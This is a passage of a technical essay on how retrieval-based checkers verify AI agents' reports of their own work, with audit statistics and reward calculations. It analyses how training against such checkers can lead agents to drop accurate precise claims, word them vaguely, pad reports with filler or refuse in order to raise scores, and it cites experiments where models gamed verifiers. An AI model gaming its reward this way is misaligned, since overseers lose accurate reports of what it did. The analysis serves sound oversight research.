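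The two searches should therefore be as different as possible, such as a fixed program and a person reading the log rather than two prompts for the same model. Someone also has to confirm the evidence each search finds, because a false match that only one search returns raises $n_1$ or $n_2$ but not the overlap, which inflates the estimate. Even then, if two automatic searches use the same store, their estimate is best treated as a rough minimum.

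### How precise the estimate is

Suppose the auditor finds that 46 of 200 sampled "unsupported" verdicts (23%) are wrong. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 29%. To halve its width, the developer would need to sample about four times as many verdicts. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that legal-software vendors exaggerate the precision of such samples. According to the paper, vendors who advertise a margin of "±5% at a 95% confidence level" really mean that they drew a random sample of 385 documents.

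The interval of 18% to 29% assumes that the 200 verdicts are independent. The three claims about the test run all depend on one tool result, so the search is likely to miss the evidence for all three or for none. A sample of 200 verdicts from 20 reports therefore gives a less precise estimate than a sample of one verdict from each of 200 reports. If several verdicts come from each report, the developer should calculate the interval by resampling whole reports.

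The 23% is the share of "unsupported" verdicts that were wrong, whereas the miss rate is the share of claims with evidence for which the checker failed to find it. Suppose the checker marked 4,000 claims supported and 1,000 unsupported. At the audit's rate, about 230 of the "unsupported" verdicts would be wrong. If the right-passage test changed 34 of the 46 wrong verdicts in the audit, about 170 of the 230 would be retrieval misses and 60 would be judging errors. If all 4,000 "supported" verdicts were correct, about 4,230 claims had evidence, and the miss rate is 170 out of 4,230, or about 4%. Auditing a sample of the "supported" verdicts would show whether that assumption holds.

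*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to use this approach for document searches, by sampling the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately, estimating how many in each group are relevant, and combining the two estimates. It also shows that the resulting recall estimate can be too high on average. In its example, a search returns 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so recall is 25%. The other 3,000 are among 100,000 unretrieved documents. With samples of 100 from each group, the estimated recall averages 31%.

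About one time in twenty, the sample of unretrieved documents will contain nothing relevant, and the search will appear to have perfect recall. Webber notes that this gives people who evaluate their own search a reason to keep the sample small.

A large sample can also contain few useful cases. In the legal study that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed, an expert read 1,000 randomly chosen documents and considered 73 relevant. The measured recall of one review process was 64.4%, with an interval from 52.3% to 75.3%. The interval is wide because the recall estimate depends almost entirely on the 73 relevant documents. Seeded claims avoid this problem because every true one counts towards the miss rate.

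### Why one average is not enough

The following invented results for 1,000 seeded claims show how much an average can hide:

| Type of claim | Claims | Evidence missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value from one tool result | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| A change to a file | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| The order of two events | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Work on every item in a set | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |

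The last two types account for 15% of the claims but 70% of the misses, so the 9% average understates their miss rate. They include "I ran the tests after the last edit" and "I read every file", which are among the most important claims to check. A developer who knew only the average would trust an "unsupported" verdict on such a claim far too much. The average would also change if the agent made more claims of one type, even if the search stayed the same.

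A random audit of 200 claims from this mix would include only about ten that cover every item in a set. Webber discusses the standard remedy, *stratified sampling*. The developer samples each type separately, taking more from the types that matter or vary most, and then estimates the overall rate by weighting each type's result by how common that type is.

Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't show that a type of verdict has a low error rate. If 20 verdicts of one type contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that it takes 59 error-free cases to show that the rate is at most 5%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%. To show that the rate is at most 5% for each of ten types, with 95% confidence that all ten conclusions are right, the developer needs 104 error-free cases of each type.

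These guarantees hold only if the search was finalized before anyone saw the audit results. Suppose the auditor finds that the checker keeps missing `alembic downgrade`, and the developer adds that command to its queries. The checker will do better on the audited claims, partly because the developer fitted it to them. The developer needs a fresh sample to measure the revised search.

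## How missed evidence changes what training rewards

An auditor can notice that a checker missed evidence and correct its verdict, but nobody reviews individual verdicts during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts the same task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the choices behind the higher scores more likely. If the score depends on a checker's verdicts, an agent that loses points for accurate claims because the checker missed the evidence will make such claims less often, even if its training doesn't directly reward deception.

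How much missed evidence matters depends on the scoring rule. The calculations below assume that the judge accepts every accurate claim whose evidence it receives, so missed evidence is the only cause of errors on accurate claims.

### When leaving out an accurate claim pays

Suppose a claim marked supported earns 1 point, a claim marked unsupported costs $\lambda$ points, and a claim the agent leaves out earns nothing. If the search misses the evidence for an accurate claim with probability $m$, stating the claim earns on average

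$$(1-m) - \lambda m = 1 - m(1+\lambda)$$

This is negative once $m$ exceeds $1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 3$ the threshold is 25%, so the agent does better by leaving out any accurate claim whose evidence the search misses more than a quarter of the time. With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 50%.

The invented miss rates from the last section show which claims would go first:

| Type of claim | Miss rate | Average reward at $\lambda = 3$ | Largest $\lambda$ at which stating it pays |
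|---|---|---|---|
| A value from one tool result | 2% | 0.92 | 49 |
| A change to a file | 6% | 0.76 | 16 |
| The order of two events | 35% | −0.40 | 1.9 |
| Work on every item in a set | 56% | −1.24 | 0.8 |

The average miss rate in that example was 9%, below the 25% threshold. Training on this reward would still lead the agent to stop saying that it ran the tests after the last edit or that it read every file.

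Lowering the penalty creates a different problem. An agent is often unsure whether a claim is true, and the penalty determines how sure it has to be. If the agent thinks a claim has probability $c$ of being true, and the checker catches every false claim, then stating it pays when

$$c > \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-m)}$$

With $\lambda = 3$ and no misses, the agent should state only claims that are at least 75% likely to be true, which seems a reasonable standard. A miss rate of 10% raises this threshold to 83%, and 20% raises it to 94%. For the agent to keep making claims about every item in a set, the developer would need a penalty below 0.8. No single penalty suits both these claims and claims whose evidence the search always finds, because at 0.8 the agent would gain on average by stating a claim of the second kind even if it were only 45% likely to be true.

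### Vague claims and filler

The agent can also keep a claim but word it more vaguely, which makes it much easier to confirm. A judge can confirm "all 212 tests passed after the last edit" only by finding a test run from after that edit, but might accept "the tests pass" based on any of several dozen runs.

Suppose the search misses the precise claim's evidence 30% of the time and the vague one's 5% of the time. With $\lambda = 3$, the precise claim earns −0.2 on average and the vague one 0.8. If the penalty is removed, the agent no longer gains by omitting the precise claim, but the vague claim still earns more on average (0.95 versus 0.70). To make the two equal at $\lambda = 3$, a supported precise claim would have to earn about 2.4 points instead of 1.

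Under a precision score, which is the share of claims marked supported, the agent raises its expected score by dropping any claim whose evidence the search finds less often than it does, on average, for the other claims. For example, if a report has ten accurate claims, and the search finds evidence for eight of them 95% of the time and for the other two 60% of the time, its expected score is 0.88. Dropping those two claims raises it to 0.95. This score has no fixed threshold like the 25% above. If the search found evidence for the other claims 95% of the time, even a claim with a 94% rate would lower the expected score slightly.

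An all-or-nothing reward is given only if every claim in the report passes. If the search misses the evidence for each claim 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, a report with ten accurate claims passes 35% of the time and one with five passes 59% of the time. If three of the ten claims depend on the same tool result, as the claims about the test run do, the search has to find only eight pieces of evidence, and the report passes 43% of the time.

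The next table applies all three rules to the report with eight easy claims and two hard ones. The last row adds ten *filler claims*, which are true and easy to confirm but not useful to the reader, such as "the repository contains a README".

| Version of the report | Points per claim ($\lambda = 3$) | Precision | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 5.2 | 0.88 | 24% |
| The two hard claims left out | 6.4 | 0.95 | 66% |
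| The two hard claims made vague | 8.0 | 0.95 | 60% |
| All ten claims and ten filler claims | 15.2 | 0.94 | 24% |

The highest-scoring way to write a report depends on the scoring rule. Awarding points per claim encourages filler, an all-or-nothing reward encourages omission, and all three changes raise a precision score. Every version of the report is accurate, so a developer who checked only for false statements would not notice a problem.

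### What the theory of noisy verifiers promises

Researchers have studied wrong verdicts in training mostly for mathematics and programming, where a *verifier* checks an answer against a key or runs a program's tests. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues ask whether a verifier's errors only slow learning or change what the model ends up learning.

They analyse a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. Let $\delta_{FN}$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects and $\delta_{FP}$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

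$$J = (1-\delta_{FN}) - \delta_{FP} = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero the wrong answers take over. As long as $J$ is positive, errors affect only the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

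The checker from the last section flagged 15% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones as unsupported, so its $J$ is $1 - 0.15 - 0.05 = 0.80$. By the same rule, training would take about 1.25 times as long, which most developers would accept.

False rejections make the slowdown worse late in training. Without them, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, so cutting the last errors tenfold takes about three times as many steps. Any false rejections slow the decline to inverse proportion to the number of steps, and the same reduction takes about ten times as many. This happens because training divides rewards by their standard deviation. When nearly every answer is correct and the verifier accepts all the correct ones, the standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it magnifies the few remaining differences in reward. False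 rejections keep the standard deviation large, which weakens this effect.

### Where the promise fails for reports

This result assumes that the verifier rejects every correct answer at the same rate. That may be a fair approximation when all correct answers to a question contain the same number. It is a poor approximation for reports, because the agent chooses which claims to make and the search misses evidence for some claims much more often than for others.

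Suppose that all the reports are accurate, but some make a precise claim whose evidence the search misses 30% of the time, and others make a vague claim whose evidence it misses 5% of the time. If a claim earns 1 when judged supported and 0 when judged unsupported, the vague reports earn 0.95 on average and the precise ones 0.70. Subtracting the group average doesn't remove this difference, because GRPO subtracts the same number from both. The same equation then describes the share of precise reports, with the difference of 0.25 in place of $J$. Because 0.25 is positive, that share falls toward zero, as the share of wrong answers does in the original model when $J$ is positive.

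Rad and colleagues did not analyse unequal miss rates among correct answers, so this extension is an inference from their model. It also suggests that the drift could go unnoticed for some time. If the checker accepts a false precise claim 5% of the time, the accurate version earns 0.65 more than the false one. Training would therefore discourage false claims faster than precise ones, and a developer who checked the results early would mainly see honesty improve.

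Missed evidence doesn't distort what training rewards if it affects every report in a group equally. If all the reports state that the tests passed, and the search misses the evidence each time, they all lose the same amount and subtracting the group average cancels the loss. But if one report avoids the loss by omitting or rewording the claim, it scores higher than the others, and training rewards that change.

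Real verifiers err at different rates on different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. One verifier in the survey, working without an answer key, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. These measurements were made outside training, and the errors were in judging answers rather than finding evidence, but they show how far an average error rate can be from the rate on hard cases.

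### What experiments with wrong rewards found

The survey also collects experiments in which researchers trained models with known errors in the reward. All the figures in this table come from Gupta and Joshi:

| Error in the reward | Score with the error | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed rewards on 40% of mathematics questions | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Random errors on programs at $J = 0.3$, mostly rejections of correct ones | 16.0 | 20.8 |
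| Random errors on programs at $J = 0.3$, mostly acceptances of wrong ones | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| A rule-based checker's natural rejections of correct answers | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers triggered by the word "python" | 0.6 | 85.6 |

The first result looks like a large improvement, since the model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 4.8 before training. It fits the theory, because reversing 40% of the rewards leaves $J$ at 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst. Completely random rewards also raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A high score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn from a noisy reward.

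In practice, errors usually affect more than the speed of training, because training rarely runs long enough or freely enough for the model to catch up. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. With this penalty, according to the survey, training settles at a level that depends on $J$, so more steps alone may not close the gap. In experiments with this kind of penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

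The second and third rows of the table suggest that false rejections harm training somewhat less than false acceptances at equal $J$. The last row is the extreme case, where a model can learn to produce a word that reliably triggers acceptance, after which correct answers bring no extra reward.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They call an error *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response and *random* if it doesn't. A model can learn to avoid only systematic errors. A search that misses precise claims more often than vague ones makes a systematic error.

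In two examples from the survey, models learned to avoid false rejections by changing the form of their answers, which is close to the behaviour this section predicts for agents. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to answer in Chinese. In the other example, models learned to put their answers in the box format that a mathematics checker could read.

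These changes did little harm because the question still required a particular answer, and a model that switches to Chinese has to solve the same problem. But an agent's report has no answer key listing the claims it must contain, so an agent can avoid false rejections by telling the reader less.

### Evidence from training for factuality

Some researchers have trained language models on rewards that count supported claims. The models answer questions from memory instead of reporting on their own work, and none of the experiments deliberately varies how often the search fails. The experiments still show what a model does when its reward depends on making claims that a search can confirm.

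Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use a reward with three terms. If an answer contains $T$ claims, of which the checker marks $F$ supported, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + w_d \log(1+F) + w_r \cdot B$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, which Chen and colleagues call relevance, $B$ is 1 if a model judges the answer better than a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The checker is a faster version of VeriScore.

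They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of the terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a separate model chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
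| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($w_d = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($w_d = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($w_d = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision term alone, the model made more supported claims instead of limiting itself to a few safe ones, but its win rate fell, which Chen and colleagues attribute to less relevant facts. Adding the detail term made the problem worse, as the model inflated both precision and detail with general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes gave one sentence about him and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

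The 1 in the denominator probably explains why the answers did not shrink. A report with one supported claim earns 0.5, while a report with 30 earns 0.97. In the example with eight easy claims and two hard ones, the full report earns about 0.80. Dropping the two hard claims raises the reward to about 0.84, but dropping an easy claim as well lowers it to 0.83. The formula stops the report from shrinking indefinitely, but it still rewards dropping the claims whose evidence is hardest to find.

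In this example, a detail term could in principle make those two claims worth keeping, but only if its weight were above roughly 0.34. Chen and colleagues tested weights only up to 0.1, where the win rate had already fallen below 50% even with the relevance term. When a reward depends on the number of supported claims, a model can earn it most easily by making claims that are easy to support.

The fall in unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.1 per answer is harder to interpret, because the published results don't show how many of the claims the model dropped were false. Many surely were, but 94% of the "unsupported" claims in VeriScore's human study were merely inconclusive, so some of the dropped claims may have been accurate ones that the search could not confirm.

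The loss of detail is clearer in an earlier stage of the same training. For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten answers from the original model, kept the one with the highest precision, and trained the model to imitate the kept answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision probably contributed to this fall, although this stage also taught the model a new reasoning format.

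#### What an independent reproduction found

Amatya and colleagues retrained this method and four others on the same Llama model and confirmed that Chen and colleagues' reward rises with the number of filler claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1.

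A reward that favors filler doesn't prove that training increased filler. Filler claims appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, at the low end of the range for the methods that produced long answers, and the retraining lasted only about a tenth as long as the original. The falling win rate in the original experiments is better evidence that models respond to this incentive.

Under FAITH, another of the five methods, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Measurements by Amatya and colleagues suggest that the main cause was the first stage of training, in which the model imitated short answers to quiz questions, rather than omission under the factuality reward. They do write that the reward credits brevity, but answers were already down to three words before it was applied, and it left the length unchanged. FAITH's scores also show how misleading precision can be. Its biographies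 had the highest precision of all the models tested, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims each.

A third method, KnowRL, has a reward term that looks up Wikipedia pages by title. Open-ended questions don't come with a title, so the term gives no useful signal on them. This retrieval miss affects every answer alike, so it doesn't reward the model for leaving anything out.

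KnowRL's other reward terms do create such pressure. A correct answer scores 2, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 1. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering scores $3p - 1$ on average, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds. False rejections would raise that threshold. A model that is right 80% of the time should answer, but if the checker rejected 20% of its correct answers, only 64% of its answers would be marked correct and it would score higher by refusing.

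In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the refusal rate reached 97% to 100%. In a fifth, which used an introductory training stage and the learning rate from the original paper, it stayed near 0.2%. All five runs used the same rule for refusals, so the incentive alone did not determine the outcome. The researchers also found a formatting error that hid part of each answer from the factuality term and cut the number of extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per answer. Fixing the error did not prevent the high refusal rates, so the lost facts did not cause them.

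The refusals raised the published accuracy metric, which ignores refused questions. On a set of 500 short factual questions, the accuracy of KnowRL's released model rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, even though its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Amatya and colleagues also checked the same biographical claims separately against web search results and against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia passages supported about two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. In a separate sample, two annotators nearly always agreed with "supported" verdicts based on web results. If those verdicts are right here too, a reward based on the Wikipedia passages would miss about 60% of these accurate claims. At that rate, leaving out an accurate claim gets a higher reward on average than including it if the penalty for an "unsupported" verdict is above about 0.67.

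Some of the wrong verdicts in such a reward probably come from misreading the search results rather than from the search itself. In the same audit, the annotators confirmed only 65% of VeriScore's rejections on the claims where they agreed with each other. They read the search results supplied with each claim, so the other 35% were most likely reading errors.

#### Rewards that treat missing evidence differently

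Under the rewards discussed so far, an accurate claim counts as failed when retrieval misses its evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this problem. Before the main training, they collect claims from the model's answers and check them against Wikipedia. They then train a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims, leaving out those labelled "not enough information" (NEI). A miss therefore removes a training example but doesn't train the reward model to treat an accurate claim as false.

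Missed evidence can still affect training through the other part of the reward. For each question, the researchers build a checklist of supported facts and reward answers that cover it. This counteracts omission, whereas they report that rewards based on FActScore consistently increased precision but reduced coverage. But a fact the search missed isn't on the checklist, so the model gets no coverage reward for including it. The model has less incentive to omit the fact than if it were penalised, but the reward still favours facts that are easy to find.

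All-or-nothing rewards also differ in how heavily they penalise missed evidence. A reward that fails a report for any unsupported claim penalises misses heavily, as the 35% pass rate above illustrates, but one that fails it only for contradicted claims would not penalise them at all. *Only Say What You Know* compares an all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR, with a reward based on the share of claims that VeriScore marks supported. It is unclear from the published comparison which of the two rules Binary RAR follows when the search finds no evidence.

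| Model | No further training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Training to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 24.2 |

The scores combine precision with the number of supported claims, so an answer that leaves out a lot should score badly. The two rewards ended within 0.7 points of each other on every model, which suggests that the binary reward didn't cause much more omission than the other reward did. Training the models to abstain when they were likely to be wrong was far more damaging. These averages would not show a shift from precise claims to vague ones, because VeriScore counts each as one claim.

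### From factual answers to agent reports

Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work published up to September 2026, write that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist". Of the 46 studies in their collection that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The arithmetic in this section shows what each reward encourages at a given miss rate, and experiments by Chen and colleagues show that a model rewarded for the number of supported claims can drift towards irrelevant facts. The claim that an agent would stop reporting accurate details of its own work because searches often miss the evidence is an inference.

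The effect may be weaker in practice. An agent usually also earns a reward for completing the task, and this may outweigh the score for the report. Models also don't exploit every weakness in a reward. In one experiment in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and the model exploited only six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. In the experiments with trigger words, the damage depended on how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it before training. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too small an advantage for the model to exploit it.

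If the same pattern holds for reports, a small difference in miss rates may have no visible effect, while a large one could matter quickly. Training would reinforce vague claims sooner than an unusual trigger word, because agents already write sentences like "the tests pass" without any training, whereas a model has to produce the trigger word by chance before it can exploit it.

A developer could easily mistake this drift for progress. Suppose half of an agent's claims are precise and half are vague, and the search misses existing evidence for 30% of the precise claims and 5% of the vague ones. The overall miss rate is 17.5%. If training eliminates the precise claims, the miss rate falls to 5% even though the search is no better. Rerunning the checker on a fixed set of seeded claims would show that the search hadn't changed. Counting the reports that still include which tests ran, and when,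 would show how much of that detail readers had lost.

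## Searching again and allowing for a known miss rate

A developer who has measured a high miss rate can improve the search, or keep it and give its "not found" results less weight. Improving the search comes first because some repairs take almost no effort.

### Better searches, cheapest first

The easiest fix is an exact lookup. A program can store the parts of each tool call in separate fields, such as the command, file path, time and exit code (the number a command returns when it ends, zero for success). To check that all 212 tests passed after the last edit, the program finds the last command that started a known test runner, reads its result and looks for later file writes. It can search all 4,000 events in seconds, and the agent's plans can't displace the evidence in the results.

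Exact lookups fail when the fields don't mean what the program assumes. A search for `pytest` misses tests that the agent started with `make test`. The opposite error is also possible, because `pytest | tail -5`, which prints only the last five lines of output, normally returns the exit code of `tail` and so signals success even when tests fail. An empty lookup is informative only if the log recorded that kind of event. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) uses a log format that marks each field as observed, derived or unknown, and includes a "capture manifest" that shows which channels the recorder covered and whether the log was cut short. The checker can then tell which "not found" results are reliable.

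The next option, which takes more computation, is to combine keyword search with *embedding search*, which turns passages into lists of numbers and ranks them by closeness of meaning. Keyword search is good at finding exact names such as `config.py`, while embedding search can connect "rolled back the migration" with `alembic downgrade -1`, although they share no words. Both can still rank the agent's statement that the tests pass above the line `212 passed in 94.6s`, because the statement is closer to the claim in both wording and meaning. Restricting the search to tool results before ranking prevents this.

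Rewriting queries takes one model call per claim. A program collects the commands, tools and file names that occur in the log, and a model writes its queries from that list instead of guessing what the agent might have typed. This repairs searches that missed because the query and the log used different words. It fails if the model doesn't recognise that `./ci/run.sh` runs the tests, or if the new query is narrower than the claim. A search for `pytest tests/unit` may return a successful run of part of the suite, which a careless judge could accept as proof that the whole suite passed. Running the same seeded claims with and without each repair shows how many misses it removes.

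### Having the agent cite its evidence

The agent can roughly locate its evidence, so the report format can require it to cite the event behind each claim. The sentence about the tests would then cite event 3,900. *AgentTriage* (2026) does this for security diagnoses. Each claim carries a value and the identifiers of the supporting events, and a validator checks the value, the required event types and whether the cited events are admissible. If the record can't support a complete diagnosis, the output includes an explicit "insufficient trace" result.

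Citations reduce the need to search, but they still need checking. Sauron uses a model call to compare proposed facts with the cited text. When Sanayei and colleagues turned off that call, F1 fell by 0.03 and cost fell by about a third. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the facts, so even a strong model sometimes cites text that doesn't support its claim.

A cited event can be genuine and still not prove the claim. For example, the coding agent might cite a passing run from before its last edit. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, points out that an access log can show that a server returned a page without showing that the agent received it. Even a record that the agent received the page doesn't show that the agent paid attention to it, so neither record is enough to prove a report that says "I reviewed the booking page".

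Security features don't prove that a log is complete either. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a signature is evidence that a particular key or identity signed a record, and a logger's capture is evidence that an event passed through the logging path. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's signed log passes its integrity check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. Other people could use that account, so the sender of the fourth email remains unknown. If the agent cited the log to support a claim that it sent only three, the claim would still be undecidable.

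The checker therefore has to search beyond the cited events when a claim contains "last", "only" or "every". It should also search when a citation fails. An agent that types 3,090 instead of 3,900 in a citation has made a clerical error, but its claim about the tests is still true.

### A second search for claims about to fail

A deeper search takes more work, but the checker can reserve it for claims it is about to mark unsupported. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, the first search left 135 true claims and 95 false ones marked unsupported. If the second search takes five times as much work per claim as the first, running it on those 230 claims roughly doubles the total work. If it finds the evidence for 60% of the 135 true claims but also turns up misleading passages that lead the judge to accept 5 of the 95 false ones, the wrong "unsupported" verdicts fall from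 135 to 54, and their share of all "unsupported" verdicts falls from 59% to 38%.

The second search is less useful when more of the agent's claims are false. In the example, it rescues 81 true claims and lets through 5 false ones. With 500 true and 500 false claims, the same rates would rescue 45 and let through 25. Because only failing claims are searched again, the procedure can only raise an agent's score. To estimate how many false claims have been marked as supported, the developer can also run the deeper search on a random sample of supported claims.

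The second search also has to differ from the first. Asking the same ranked search for more results helps if the evidence was just below the cut-off, but not if it is in a subagent's record that the search can't open. A checker could decide when to search again using the method in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), which sets a calibrated threshold on retrieval scores and reports whether any passage meets it. If none does, the checker can search again before calling a judge. This method would miss cases in which the agent's own plans score highly, so the checker should still run the second search on failing claims.

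### Longer packets can lower accuracy

Finding more passages doesn't help if the judge then overlooks the right one. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested how much the surrounding text affects fact-checking. They took claims from three fact-verification datasets and placed the evidence for each, as a single block, at 11 positions in prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The rest of the prompt was filler from Wikipedia's article about llamas. Five open-weight models had to answer "supports" or "refutes".

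The table shows results for three of the models on FEVEROUS, a dataset of Wikipedia claims. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the four prompt lengths.

| Judge | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.79–0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 |
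| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 | 0.67–0.76 |

The smallest model was affected most. With the evidence in the middle of a 16,000-token prompt, its accuracy was 0.52, close to guessing and well below the 0.62 it reached with no evidence. Accuracy generally fell as prompts grew, but both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

The study doesn't measure false "unsupported" verdicts, because the models had no such label to choose. Its filler text was irrelevant, while extra passages from a log may contain a second proof or a convincing look-alike. Extra text may also affect stronger models less. Putting the whole log into Sauron's input slightly raised its accuracy, as the first section described, although those logs were short. The results are most worrying for developers who use small models as judges to save money.

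A checker can search widely and still keep the packet short by putting the passages most likely to be evidence first. It can also split the passages into several packets and accept the claim if any one packet proves it, but each added packet is another chance to accept a false claim. If the judge wrongly accepts a false claim on 2% of packets, and the errors are independent, using ten packets raises the rate to 18%. Splitting can also separate pieces of evidence that only prove a claim together, so the checker has to carry partial findings from one packet to the next.

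### Calibrating recall

Even a repaired search will miss some evidence. *Recall calibration* measures how much the search misses at each depth and uses the result to interpret "not found". Depth is the number of ranked passages the judge reads for a claim, split across as many packets as needed.

The developer starts with true seeded claims and runs a very deep search for each. The depth a claim needs is the rank of the last piece of evidence required to prove it. If the test result ranks 4th and the last edit ranks 130th, "after the last edit" needs a depth of 130. The recall at any depth is the share of claims that need no more than that, and the developer plots it as a curve for each type of claim. These invented figures show the corresponding miss rates, using the earlier rates for a depth of 20:

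| Depth | A value from one tool result | The order of two events |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 60% |
| 20 | 2% | 35% |
| 50 | 1% | 20% |
| 200 | 1% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 7% |

For a target miss rate of 10%, a depth of 5 is enough for single values, but the order of events needs a depth of 200. For a target of 5%, the developer would choose a depth of 20 for single values, and no depth in the table is enough for the order of events. If the curve flattens above the target, searching deeper won't find the remaining evidence, so the developer needs an exact lookup or a more complete log.

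The developer can then calculate how likely a claim is to be true when the search finds nothing. This probability is given by the earlier formula for the share of wrong "unsupported" verdicts, $tm/(tm + (1-t)f)$, with $t$ (the share of claims that are true), $m$ (the miss rate) and $f$ (the share of false claims flagged) measured for one type of claim at one depth. For example, suppose 90% of claims that the tests passed after the last edit are true. At depth 20, with $m = 0.35$ and $f = 0.95$, the probability is $0.315 / (0.315 + 0.095)$, or 77%. At depth 200, the miss rate is 8%. If $f$ falls to 0.92 because the judge now sees more of the earlier test runs and sometimes mistakes one for the final run, the probability is $0.072 / (0.072 + 0.092)$, or 44%.

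So at depth 20, a claim that the search fails to confirm is still probably true. Even at depth 200, it has close to an even chance of being true. Lowering that chance to 10% would require a miss rate of about 1%, which for this claim probably requires an exact lookup. These probabilities also depend on how often the agent's claims are true. If only half of such claims were true, the probability would be 27% at depth 20 and 8% at depth 200.

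The same figures help in deciding when to stop searching. After a failed search at depth 20, continuing to depth 200 would find proof for about 59% of the unconfirmed claims about order, but only about 8% of those about single values. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes deciding when to stop by comparing the cost of reading more documents with the value of what they might contain. In its tests on patent searches and systematic reviews, this generally did better than aiming for a fixed recall, under the costs and payoffs the paper assumed.

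Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, instead stop once the documents already read contain enough information for a decision. In most cases the conclusions matched those based on all the evidence, but the method does not guarantee recall. A checker can use a similar rule to stop as soon as it finds proof, but the rule helps less when it has found none.

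### What a statistical guarantee covers

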